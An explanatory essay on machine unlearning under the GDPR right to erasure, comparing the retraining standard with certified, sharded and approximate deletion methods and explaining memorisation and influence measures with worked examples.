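# Should erasing personal data from an AI model mean matching a model retrained without it?

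## What a deletion request asks of a trained model

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to remove the effect of particular data from a trained model. Much of it exists because people in the European Union, and in places with similar laws, can require an organisation to delete the personal data it holds about them. This is called the right to erasure, or the right to be forgotten. An organisation can delete someone from a customer file by removing their row, but a model trained on that file has no such row. Most researchers have therefore settled on an indirect definition of deletion, the retraining standard, under which a model has erased a person's data when nobody can distinguish it from a model trained without that data.

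The UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records from half a million participants, who may withdraw at any time, and researchers have trained thousands of classifiers on those records. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) reproduced an email in which the Biobank told one of them that some participants no longer wanted anyone to use their data. Deleting those people's records from a spreadsheet takes a few minutes, but the classifiers have already learned from them. Researchers call the withdrawn records the forget set and the remaining records the retain set. The retrained model is the result of running the same training procedure again on the retain set alone.

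### How a record gets into a model

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training sets their values. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe the usual procedure for neural networks. The parameters start at random values. The training program draws an example, or more often a small batch, and calculates the loss, a number that measures the error in the model's predictions. It then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss. It repeats these steps with the next batch until it has gone through the whole dataset, usually many times and in shuffled order.

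A simple example shows why nobody can just subtract a person's contribution from a trained model. Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, which starts at 0, and each training step moves w one fifth of the way towards the right answer for the current record. Ann's record has the answer 3 and Ben's has the answer 1. Training on Ann's record first moves w from 0 to 0.6, and training on Ben's then moves it to 0.68. If Ann asks for deletion, subtracting the 0.6 that her step added leaves 0.08, but training on Ben's record alone would have given 0.2. The subtraction fails because the size of Ben's step depended on where Ann's had left w.

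Training a real network repeats this over a vast number of steps and parameters, with every update depending on all the earlier ones. Bourtoule and colleagues add that the random order of the batches makes the influence of any one piece of data even harder to trace, since two runs on identical data end with different parameters. Guidance from the French data protection authority, CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), likewise describes the contribution of each piece of data to a complex model as "diffuse".

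There are exceptions. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, stores some of its training records, as Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) pointed out in *Algorithms that remember*. If a chatbot looks things up in an attached database, someone can delete entries from that database. CNIL treats both as cases where a person can exercise their rights more or less directly. Deletion is difficult for other trained models, including the large language models behind most current chatbots.

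How much of a person's data a model's parameters retain depends a good deal on how unusual the data are. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, illustrate this with a dataset of shapes. A model retrained after two circles and a star are deleted still recognises the deleted circles, because it can learn from the many circles that remain. It gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain. Recognising the circles is generalisation, in which a model uses patterns from many examples to handle cases it never trained on. The original model's recognition of the star was memorisation, in which a model does much better on an example because that example was in its training data. Their most extreme example is a photograph of a cat mislabelled as a chair. A model can learn to answer "chair" for that picture only by training on it, since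 nothing else in the data would lead to that answer.

A model may memorise personal data or infer it from other data, and the two are often mixed together. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a training text containing "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". The digits can't be predicted from any general pattern, so a model that reliably completes the sentence has almost certainly memorised it. The paper's other example has one sentence about Carlos going to a birthday party at Susan's house on Thursday and another about Susan's home being in Philadelphia. A model can infer from these that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, a fact that appears in no document. If Carlos asks for deletion, it is not obvious whether the sentence about Susan's home belongs in his forget set, since it doesn't mention him and is her data.

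Researchers have two main ways of showing that a model retains its training data. One is extraction, which means getting the model to output the data. For example, a researcher could type the start of the sentence about Susan and see whether the number follows. CNIL gives a more realistic example of an AI model for insurers, trained on real claims, that reveals a particular claimant's financial settlement in reply to certain questions.

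Membership inference recovers less. It guesses from the model's behaviour whether a given record was in the training data, for instance because the model is unusually confident about that record. Veale and colleagues cite a successful attack of this kind on a model built from hospital discharge records. Learning only that someone's record was in a dataset can still do harm. If a clinic trained its model entirely on records of patients with dementia, a correct guess that a neighbour's record was among them would reveal that the neighbour has dementia.

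### Four things an organisation can do

An organisation that accepts a deletion request has four different remedies available, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

An organisation can delete the record from its datasets. This is ordinary database work, although finding every copy is harder than it sounds. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's photographs should cover only portraits, or also family pictures or pictures where the person is walking past in the background. However the organisation draws that line, deleting the pictures does not change a model that has already trained on them.

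A developer can also keep the data out of future training. OpenAI, for example, lets people delete their ChatGPT conversations and choose whether it uses their chats to improve its models. CNIL suggests that developers who collect data from the web could keep rejection lists of people who have objected, so that they never gather those people's data. These measures affect future models but don't change the one already in service.

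Researchers have mostly worked on remedies that rebuild or alter the model. The organisation can retrain it on the retain set, which CNIL calls the most effective technique available, or try to adjust the existing parameters to come close to what retraining would have produced. Retraining is slow and, for the largest models, extremely expensive, which is why researchers look for alternatives.

Finally, the organisation can suppress certain outputs, either with a filter between the model and the user or with further training that makes the model less likely to produce them. The data still influences the parameters, but the organisation hopes that users won't see it. Under OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, a person can ask the company to stop certain information about them from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. The company weighs each request against considerations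 such as the public interest, and makes no promise in that document about the model's parameters. Bogen and colleagues note that suppression may also require the organisation to keep the data, since a filter that must catch Susan's phone number may need a stored copy of it.

CNIL accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate, provided they are effective and hard to get around. Most of the research literature uses a stricter standard, which the law did not require.

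### From a legal right to a retrained model

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lets a data subject, the person whom the data concern, obtain erasure "without undue delay" from the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. One of six grounds must apply, such as that the person has withdrawn the consent on which the processing rested, that the controller no longer needs the data, or that the processing was unlawful. Exceptions include freedom of expression, public health, some research and legal claims. A controller that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing them that the person wants links and copies erased. The article refers throughout to erasing "personal data" and does not mention models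 or retraining.

The technical goal is in fact older than the adopted text. In 2015 two computer scientists at Columbia University, Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, proposed that systems should be able to remove data and reverse their effects "so that all future operations run as if the data had never existed". There were precedents for removing a record's effect from one particular type of model, but Cao and Yang gave the general idea its name. (The paper's standing has held up: Columbia University lists a Test of Time award for it from 2025.)

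Research on removing data from trained models took its legal motivation from a ruling by the EU's highest court, under which Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014. The ruling is a slightly odd basis for that research, because Google complied by blocking outputs. Veale and colleagues later observed that the company appeared to filter results before they reached the user and to leave its trained search model alone. The best-known example of the right to be forgotten in practice was therefore a case of suppression, while the research aimed at something much more demanding.

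Privacy was only one of Cao and Yang's three motives. They also wanted security systems to recover after an attacker had slipped bad examples into the training data, and recommendations to recover from mistakes. For example, a colleague had lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and news about the show kept arriving on the colleague's phone even after he had deleted the search. In both cases, the user wants the system to behave "as if the data had never existed."

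"Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning" (Cao and Yang, 2015) defines completeness as how often a system that has forgotten data gives the same prediction as one retrained from scratch without it. The paper also measures speed. Retraining a detector for malicious JavaScript took over a day. The paper's method, which stores running totals and subtracts the deleted record's share, took less than a second, and the resulting detector matched the retrained one on every test input.

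Cao and Yang also argued that matching the retrained system should satisfy someone worried about privacy. If the two systems give the same answer to every possible input, an attacker who queries the system cannot discover that the deleted data were ever in it. This seems right, at least for an attacker who never saw the system before the deletion. But matching hides only the fact that the record was there. It does not limit what someone can infer from the system about the same person using everybody else's records, which may be what many people who ask for deletion care about.

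Later researchers tied the goal more tightly to the law. Ginart and colleagues, starting from the Biobank email and the GDPR, defined deletion as an operation whose result has the same probability distribution as the result of retraining. The definition compares distributions because training is random. Bourtoule and colleagues adopted a similar definition, explicitly to hold machine learning to the right to be forgotten, and argued that actually retraining on the remaining data gives the data's owner a certificate of removal. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) approached the problem from cryptography. In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, they complained that discussion of the right had offered only an intuitive notion of deletion, and set out to define what to expect of any organisation that collects data, whether or not it trains models.

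The field then grew quickly. Bogen and colleagues counted 810 preprints on unlearning up to early December 2024, 428 of them from that year. The abstracts of at least 106 mention the GDPR or the right to be forgotten. Many of the others had different aims, such as removing dangerous knowledge or an artist's style from a model. Triantafillou and colleagues think this mix of aims has caused confusion, and propose the word "untraining" for the narrower task of reversing the effect of particular training examples. An individual's deletion request calls for untraining, though most papers still call it unlearning.

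Over time, researchers came to present their reading of the law almost as fact. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, states that companies must "eliminate any trace of the data from all relevant models". But Bogen and colleagues, whose team includes lawyers, describe the application of Article 17 to trained models as still very much up for debate.

Ginart and colleagues noted early on that a system could publish its entire dataset and still meet their definition of deletion, provided it published the reduced dataset after each request. The definition was never meant to guarantee confidentiality. Recent theoretical work goes much further. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls the relationship between deletion and privacy "not straightforward", and *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) traces the problem to the definition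 itself, because perfect retraining determines what the outputs are, while a privacy guarantee has to limit what they reveal.

How well retraining answers a deletion request depends largely on what the person objects to. Someone may object that a company had no business using their data at all. Retraining seems to answer that complaint very well, since the company ends up with the model it would have had without the data, and Bogen and colleagues suggest that blocking outputs may be irrelevant to such a complaint. Someone else may object that a chatbot gives out facts about their health. Retraining helps if the model had memorised those facts, but may do little if it can infer them from the records of similar people. Both people may send the same request, and the retraining standard gives them the same remedy. Neither Article 17 nor the definition settles whether the retrained model is the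 right target for erasure, given that what a model learns from one person spreads through its parameters and overlaps with what it learns from everyone else.

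## The retraining standard and the methods that meet it

To check a model against the retraining standard, a developer needs an exact meaning for "indistinguishable". Comparing the model's parameters with those of a model retrained without the deleted records fails as a test even after a perfect deletion, because two runs on identical data end with different parameters. Bourtoule and colleagues also point out that models trained on different datasets may end up with the same parameters. A single model is therefore weak evidence of the data it was trained on.

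### Comparing distributions of models

Researchers get round this by comparing probabilities. Suppose a developer could run the training program on the retain set a million times, with fresh random choices each time. Some models would come up more often than others, and that pattern is a probability distribution over models. Training on everything and then applying an unlearning method, also a million times, would give a second distribution. Unlearning is exact when the two distributions are the same. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) requires this for every training set and every forget set drawn from it, which rules out methods that work only for some deletions.

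Exact equality is hard to achieve, so most researchers accept something close to it. The usual definition of "close" has two adjustable numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). Let U be the model after unlearning and R the retrained model. Let E be any property that a model may or may not have, for instance that it completes the sentence about Susan with her real phone number. For every such E, both of these must hold:

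Pr[U has E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R has E] + δ

Pr[R has E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U has E] + δ

When ε and δ are both 0, the two inequalities require the probabilities to be equal, which is exact unlearning again. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. Suppose that δ = 0 and 10% of retrained models would have some property. The first inequality then limits the chance after unlearning to at most 10% × 1.105, or about 11.05%, and the second requires it to be at least 10% ÷ 1.105, or about 9.05%. Someone who finds the property in a model therefore learns almost nothing about whether the developer retrained it or used a shortcut.

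Both inequalities are needed. The first alone would let the 10% chance fall to about 0.5%, because it only stops the opposite outcome from rising above 99.5%. A model that almost never does something retrained models do fairly often is easy to tell apart from them. For example, it might refuse every question about Susan when a retrained model would sometimes guess.

The other number, δ, allows for rare failures. With δ = 0, unlearning must never produce a result that retraining could not. With δ = 0.00001, it may do so up to once in 100,000 times. In practice, guarantees can be much looser than the ε of 0.1 in my example.

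*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) uses ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, so a 10% chance can fall as low as 3.7% or rise as high as 27.2%.

### Parameters or outputs

The property E can concern the parameters or only the model's answers. If the parameters are indistinguishable from those of a retrained model, so are the answers and anything else computed from them. But a filter that catches Susan's phone number could make a chatbot's answers match a retrained model's while the number stays in the parameters. The filter may be enough when users can reach the model only through the company's website. It doesn't help if the company publishes the parameters, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without it.

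Yoon and colleagues accept either measure, as long as the comparison is with a model retrained on the retain set. Research on large language models tends to compare outputs. The survey *SoK* (2025) defines the goal as matching the retrained model's output distribution as closely as possible. Its definition includes methods that leave the model unchanged and alter only the input, such as by adding examples to the user's prompt.

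Even a model whose parameters are numerically close to a retrained model's can reveal that a deleted record was in its training data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a simple model in which each training record affects one weight of its own. That weight is above zero if the record was in the training data and exactly zero otherwise. If a deletion method shrinks the weight from 5 to 0.001, the model is extremely close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees the 0.001 knows that the record was there. This is why the definitions compare probabilities rather than distances, and why many methods add random noise, so that a small remaining difference is hard to detect.

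### Differential privacy

The two inequalities come from differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the distribution of an algorithm's output. A training program is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record, the resulting models satisfy the same inequalities. The guarantee covers everyone in the data from the start, whether or not they ask for deletion.

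A developer who trains this way can answer Ann's deletion request by leaving the model alone, because it is already nearly indistinguishable from one trained without her record. As Guo and colleagues put it, if an algorithm never memorises its training data, nobody need worry about removing them. Deletion doesn't require differential privacy, though. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which answers by looking up the most similar stored record, isn't differentially private, but deleting a record from it is trivial.

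Bourtoule and colleagues rejected this route because each record still has some small influence under differential privacy, and they held that a forgotten record should have none. Removing that influence entirely would mean setting ε to 0 for every record, which would stop the model learning from the data. Someone who objects to the company having used their record at all may also feel that doing nothing is a strange way to honour a deletion request.

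The guarantee also weakens as the forget set grows. If ε is 0.1 for one record, it is 1 for ten records and 50 for five hundred. At ε = 50, the factor e^ε has 22 digits, so the inequalities rule out practically nothing. Koloskova and colleagues tested differentially private training at that very weak setting on a task that sorts images into 100 categories. Its accuracy never exceeded 20% within 50 passes through the data, while retraining without the forget set reached 60% in 34.

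### The price of simply retraining

Retraining from scratch meets the standard by definition, with ε and δ both at 0, but it takes a lot of computation. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports this figure.

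A company with 100,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second could perform 10^20 operations a second in total. At that rate, a large training run of 10^26 operations would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. The run would use nearly 28 million chip-hours and cost roughly 56 million dollars at two dollars per chip-hour.

The company might manage one retraining run. But if it started a new run for each request, the whole cluster could handle only 31 people's requests a year, even if it did nothing else. Cooper, Bogen and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that many thousands of people might make requests.

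The usual answer is batching, in which the company collects requests and removes all the records in one run. A company that retrained once a month would need about 139 days of the cluster's time each year, whether 12 people had asked or 12,000. But someone whose request just missed the monthly cut-off would wait about six weeks for a model without their data, and the old model would stay in service meanwhile. Cooper and colleagues add that even with batching, a company might have to retrain the same model many times. The cost of retraining may also be a legal ground for refusing a request.

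### Deletion by arithmetic

Some models are so simple that deletion is exact and takes very little computation. Suppose a company's model of its salaries is their average. Five employees earn 30, 32, 34, 34 and 90 (in thousands), so the total is 220 and the average is 44. The employee earning 90 asks for deletion. The company subtracts 90 from the total, which leaves 130, and divides by the remaining four people to get 32.5. Computing the average afresh from the other four salaries gives the same number. This works because the total doesn't depend on the order in which the salaries are added, whereas in the training steps for Ann and Ben, each step depended on the one before. Cao and Yang's method of stored totals relied on the same fact.

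Guo and colleagues extended this kind of calculation to models that have no simple total. In the salary example, each salary can be pictured as pulling the average towards itself with a force equal to its distance from the average. When the average is 44, the salary of 90 pulls upwards with a force of 46. The other four pull downwards with forces of 14, 12, 10 and 10, which also add up to 46, so the average doesn't move. Deleting the 90 leaves a downward pull of 46, shared among four records. Dividing 46 by 4 gives 11.5, and subtracting that from 44 gives 32.5, which is again the correct average.

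The general version is called a Newton step. The developer calculates how the error on the deleted record changes as the parameters change, and how sharply the error on the remaining data curves, then uses both to adjust the parameters. For least-squares regression, the standard way to fit a line to data, the step gives exactly the retrained model because the curvature is the same for all parameter values.

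For logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions, the stiffness changes as the parameters move, so the step lands slightly off. The error shrinks as the training set grows, but its direction could reveal something about the deleted record. The developer therefore adds enough random noise during the original training to hide an error of that size. Guo and colleagues proved that the result satisfies the inequalities for a chosen ε, and called this guarantee certified removal.

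The errors add up with each deletion while the noise stays the same, so after enough removals the developer has to retrain. The proof also needs a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of parameters. A model with a thousand parameters needs about a billion operations, which is trivial, but one with a billion parameters needs about 10^27, ten times the large training run above. Certified removal was an advance for simple models, but nobody could run it in this form on a chatbot.

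### Splitting the data in advance

At about the same time, Bourtoule and colleagues accepted that a neural network has no such shortcut and instead changed the training process. Their method is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training.

Suppose a developer divides a million records into 20 shards of 50,000 and trains a separate model on each, without sharing information between the models. The developer also divides each shard into 50 slices of 1,000 records. Each model trains on its first slice, continues on the first two together, then on the first three, and so on, and the developer saves a copy of the model before adding each slice. When a user asks a question, all 20 models answer and the system returns the majority answer.

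Now Ann asks for deletion, and her record is in the thirtieth slice of the seventh shard. The other 19 models never trained on her record, so they don't change. The developer removes her record, loads the copy of the seventh model saved just before the thirtieth slice and resumes training. The deletion is exact because the resulting models have the same distribution as those from running the whole sharded procedure without her record.

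Most of the saving in computation comes from the shards. For one deletion request, using 20 shards cuts the work about twentyfold. Slices make retraining a shard at most 1.5 times as fast on average, because the later stages go over more data and take the most computation to repeat.

Bourtoule and colleagues measured the gain over full retraining with 20 shards and 50 slices. In each test, they deleted about 0.003% of the data as a single batch.

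| Task | Deleted records | Speed-up | Loss of accuracy | Expected share of shards affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points | 34% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points | 60% |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points | 86% |

The last column is calculated from their formula for batches and explains much of the fall in speed-up. Every shard that loses a record must be retrained. Eight random deletions affect about seven of the 20 shards, and 39 affect about 17. They found that sharding stops helping once there are about three times as many requests as shards. Batching, which makes full retraining practical, therefore removes much of the advantage of sharding.

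Accuracy on ImageNet, measured by how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses, fell severely. Each of the 20 models had seen only a twentieth of the examples in each category, and combining their votes didn't make up for it. Starting from a model already trained on public data helped a great deal. In one such test with ten shards, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But the guarantee then doesn't cover the public data, which is awkward when those data are photographs of people gathered from the web.

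They also suggested putting people who are likely to ask for deletion in the same shards, so that fewer models would need retraining. This would save time, though they warned that it could make predictions less fair if those people came mostly from one group.

### Guarantees for large models

SISA and certified removal date from 2019, and neither has carried over to the largest models. *FIT to Forget* (2026) calls exact methods like SISA "prohibitively expensive for modern LLMs", and *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) states that exact and certified guarantees "do not transfer to full-parameter language models". Newer work has extended both kinds of method, but with limits.

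Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, achieved exact deletion in a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The method saves copies of the model during training and logs which examples went into each step, the random seeds and the size of each step. To delete some examples, the program returns to a copy saved before the first of them appeared and replays the log, replacing each deleted example with a blank that has no effect. X compared the result with a separate run of the same calculation, and all 2,775,208,960 parameters matched. This test compared the model with one particular rerun, whereas the definition above compares whole distributions.

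The replay saved almost no time, taking 3,136 seconds against 3,183 for the original run, because X had deleted a random 5% of the examples and one of them appeared almost at the start. With a single deleted example at a random point, the program must repeat half of the run on average, and with 20 it must repeat about 95%. Replay suits a company that wants to delete data it added recently, such as last week. It also works only if the company kept the log from the beginning, and X tested it only on a single chip and on further training of existing models.

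X describes other recent exact methods that confine personal data to small add-on parts of a model or to separate sets of prompts, which a developer can rebuild with little computation. These methods seem sensible for a hospital that adapts a general model to its own records, but they don't help someone whose data was used to train the general model.

The main recent idea for certified methods is noisy fine-tuning, which the survey *SoK* (2026) describes as the typical approach for neural networks. Koloskova and colleagues first shrink the model's parameters if they are too large, then train further on the retain set alone, limiting the size of each step and adding random noise to it. If two models went through these steps, one trained on everything and one that never saw the forget set, the limits would stop them from drifting far apart, and the noise would gradually blur the remaining difference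 until nobody could tell which was which. The developer then fine-tunes normally to recover accuracy.

The method needs no assumptions about the shape of the loss, which made it, as far as Koloskova and colleagues knew, the first certified method for neural networks of any kind. But it matches a retrained model that has been through the same noisy steps, so the reference differs a little from ordinary retraining.

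The method saved only a modest amount of training at useful levels of accuracy. On a task with ten kinds of image, it reached 30% accuracy in half the time that retraining took, but hardly anyone would want a model that inaccurate. Reaching 50% took 23 passes through the data, against 30 for retraining. On a harder task, where only the last part of a larger network had to unlearn, the method took 32 passes against 34. The networks trained from scratch had about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters. Koloskova and colleagues expect difficulty with very large models, because the method adds noise to every parameter and the total noise grows with the number of parameters. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) builds on the method to reduce the loss of accuracy. The paper also stresses that "certified" means closeness to the reference distribution,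 not that a model has passed a practical test.

Large language models are therefore mostly left with approximate methods that come without proof. Researchers judge these by experiment, often on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, whom a model can know only from its training on the set. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the set and tested three methods for unlearning 5% of it. It measured how much each resulting model differed from a retrained one in how strongly it preferred right answers to wrong ones, with 0 meaning that the two distributions were identical. The methods scored 0.268, 0.050 and 0.016. The first was clearly further from the retrained model, but the margins of error of the other two overlap. Such a test is useful, but it covers only one aspect of the outputs on one set of questions. It also needs a retrained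 model for comparison, which is practical here only because the model was trained on the invented authors last.

### The case for a standard that is too expensive to meet

Yoon and colleagues defend the standard even if no one can cheaply meet it for the largest models, and would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for work that aims at it. Their main reason is that it specifies what a method should be compared with. Many tests of unlearning for language models only measure whether the model still answers questions about the deleted material correctly, and treat a lower score as better. But a retrained model may still get some of those questions right, from other sources or by guessing sensibly. A model that refuses every question would score perfectly on such a test, even though it behaves very differently from a retrained model.

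Apparently forgotten material has come back when researchers reworded the question, asked in another language, trained the model a little further, or stored its parameters with less precision. The material had been suppressed but was still in the model. These models would have passed a test that only counts wrong answers. Such a test would also miss a general skill that a model learned from the deleted data, which may survive when the model can no longer repeat the data.

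Their other argument is that the retraining standard spares companies from having to judge what a model should forget. If someone asks a company to make its model forget Stephen King, the company must decide whether that covers his life, his books, quotations from them, or the films. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, the company must decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. Different companies would decide differently. With retraining, the company only has to list the training examples to remove, and whatever a model trained without them can or cannot say is the right result.

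One objection is that matching a retrained model may not give people what they want. A retrained model may still state the deleted fact because it appears elsewhere in the data, or may invent a false answer instead. Yoon and colleagues accept both points, but reply that removing the influence of some data was never meant to guarantee that the model would be silent or accurate. They argue that a company wanting either should say so and test for it separately.

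They also don't think the standard fails because retraining is expensive. A developer who cannot retrain a huge model can use the best available substitute, such as a smaller model retrained in the same way or a copy saved before the model was trained on the data, and say what it stands in for. Using the same name for an easier goal would only hide what the developer is promising. I find this persuasive as a point about honest labelling, but it doesn't show that the standard is the right response to a deletion request, and they don't claim to settle which goal is better.

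The standard also requires some judgement. Somebody must decide which examples belong in the forget set, such as whether to include the sentence about Susan's home when Carlos asks for deletion. For approximate unlearning, somebody must also choose how to measure closeness and how much difference to allow. Yoon and colleagues say that several measures are reasonable. A company that chooses ε = 1, for example, has decided how much of a trace it is willing to leave. But once it has made those choices, whether a method meets the standard no longer depends on anyone's opinion of what the model ought to say.

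## How much one person's data changes a model

A company can fully meet the retraining standard and still end up with a model that behaves almost exactly like the old one. How much the model changes depends on the influence of the deleted records, which varies widely from one record to another. Researchers measure a record's influence by training many models with and without it, or estimate it mathematically from a single trained model.

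### Scoring a single record

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed a memorisation score in 2019, which Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, then measured on real datasets. For a training example i, with input x_i and label y_i, the score is:

mem(i) = Pr[h(x_i) = y_i, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(x_i) = y_i, with h trained on S without i]

Here S is the whole training set and h is a model that the training program produces. Both probabilities are over the random choices made in training. The score is how often the original model gives the recorded label minus how often the retrained model does. For the cat mislabelled as a chair, the score is 0.97 if models trained on it answer "chair" 98% of the time and models trained without it do so 1% of the time. For an ordinary, correctly labelled cat, the two figures might be 99% and 98%, which gives a score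 of 0.01.

This covers only a record's effect on the model's handling of that same record. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, define cross-influence, the effect of one record z′ on the model's handling of another record z:

xinf(z ⇐ z′) = E[ℓ(z), training on D and z′] − E[ℓ(z), training on D and a random record]

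D is the rest of the dataset, ℓ(z) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how the model does on z, and E is an average over training runs. The comparison is with a dataset of the same size, in which a random record from the same population has taken the place of z′. Deletion is slightly different, because it leaves a gap and puts nothing in it. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore restate the score in terms of removal, which suits the retraining standard better:

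xinf(i → j) = Pr[h(x_j) = y_j, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(x_j) = y_j, with h trained on S without i]

The two versions usually give similar answers. In the earlier example of five salaries, removing the 90 moves the average from 44 to 32.5, while replacing it with a salary of 34 moves the average to 32.8.

Kulynych and colleagues also prove that differentially private training sets an upper limit on their version of the memorisation score. With δ = 0, the limit is about 0.05 for ε = 0.1 and about 0.46 for ε = 1.

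All of these scores are for records, but deletion requests are about people. One person's sensitive data can appear in different forms across many web documents, so Kulynych and colleagues think a guarantee for a single document is often the most a language model developer can offer.

### What image classifiers memorise

Measuring the memorisation score directly would take an impractical amount of computation. For a dataset of 50,000 images, a researcher would have to leave out each image in turn and repeat the training about a hundred times to get a reasonably steady estimate, which makes five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang needed far fewer runs because they trained each network on a random 70% of the images. Any given image was in the training data of about 70% of the networks and missing from the rest. They estimated the image's score by comparing those two groups, and used the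 same networks to score every other image.

"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimates how much including an image in the training set raises the probability that a network labels it correctly. It uses 4,000 networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 4,000 trained on CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 categories, and 2,000 trained on ImageNet. For about 32% of ImageNet's training images, the increase was at least 30 percentage points. Some of these images were outliers or mislabelled, and others were unusual examples of their category. Memorisation played a far smaller role on MNIST, where thousands of handwritten 7s look much alike.

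Removing that 32% of ImageNet and retraining reduced accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random reduced it by about 2.6 points. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average ones, but losing nearly a third of the dataset still had a strikingly small effect. A test of overall accuracy would not detect the removal of one person's photograph.

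The effect of one person's data shows up in particular predictions. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images that each raised a model's chance of correctly classifying a test image of the same category by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Test images with such an influence | Share of all test images | Influenced by just one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
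| CIFAR-100 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the influential training images, which numbered at most 1,015. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall drop. Each influential image did little except help the model classify one or two images that looked like it. When the influence was above 0.4, the training and test images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs.

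A developer could save time by retraining only a network's final layer without the deleted record, but this would leave most of the memorisation in place. In another experiment, Feldman and Zhang retrained only the final layer on CIFAR-100, to see whether they could calculate memorisation scores with less computation. Only 38 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks, because the earlier layers had already memorised the images.

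These scores are for labels in image classifiers, and a language model that can recite a sentence has memorised more than a label. Training on 70% of the data probably also raises the scores a little, since each image has fewer lookalikes in the sample than in the full dataset. But the general pattern seems solid, with most records hardly mattering and some mattering a great deal to a few predictions. Feldman and Zhang found considerable overlap in the images that different types of network memorised.

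### Predicting a deletion without retraining

Training thousands of copies of a large language model is impractical. The main alternative is the influence function, which estimates, without retraining, how a model's parameters would have differed if a given record had been left out. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this statistical tool from the 1970s into modern machine learning.

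Let L(z, θ) be the loss on record z when the model's parameters are θ. Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise R(θ), the average loss over all n records. Now give one record z a small extra weight t, so that training minimises R(θ) + t × L(z, θ) instead. The best parameters shift by some amount Δ. At a minimum the slope, or gradient (written ∇), is zero, so:

∇R(θ* + Δ) + t ∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0

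The gradient of R was already zero at θ*. For a small shift it becomes approximately HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a table of numbers that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Leaving out terms that are tiny when t and Δ are both small gives:

HΔ + t ∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −t H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Each record has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting t to −1/n:

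predicted change in the parameters ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on another record, z′, gives the predicted change in the model's error on z′:

predicted change in the loss on z′ ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

If the result is positive, removing z would make the model worse on z′.

The gradient ∇L(z, θ*) measures how strongly record z pulls on the parameters. It is large when the model fits the record badly, which is why outliers tend to have high influence. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ accounts for how firmly all the other records hold the parameters in place. A pull that barely moves a parameter held by thousands of records can move it a long way if few other records affect it.

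In the salary example, if the loss on each salary is half its squared distance from θ, the curvature H is 1. The five salaries average 44, so the gradient for the salary of 90 is 44 − 90 = −46. The formula predicts that removing that salary changes the average by −46 ÷ 5 = −9.2, to 34.8. The true average without it is 32.5. The prediction falls short because H still includes the curvature of the removed record, whereas the Newton step of Guo and colleagues uses only the curvature of the four that remain. With five records, the error is a fifth of the true change. With 50,000 records, it would be about 1/50,000 of the true change.

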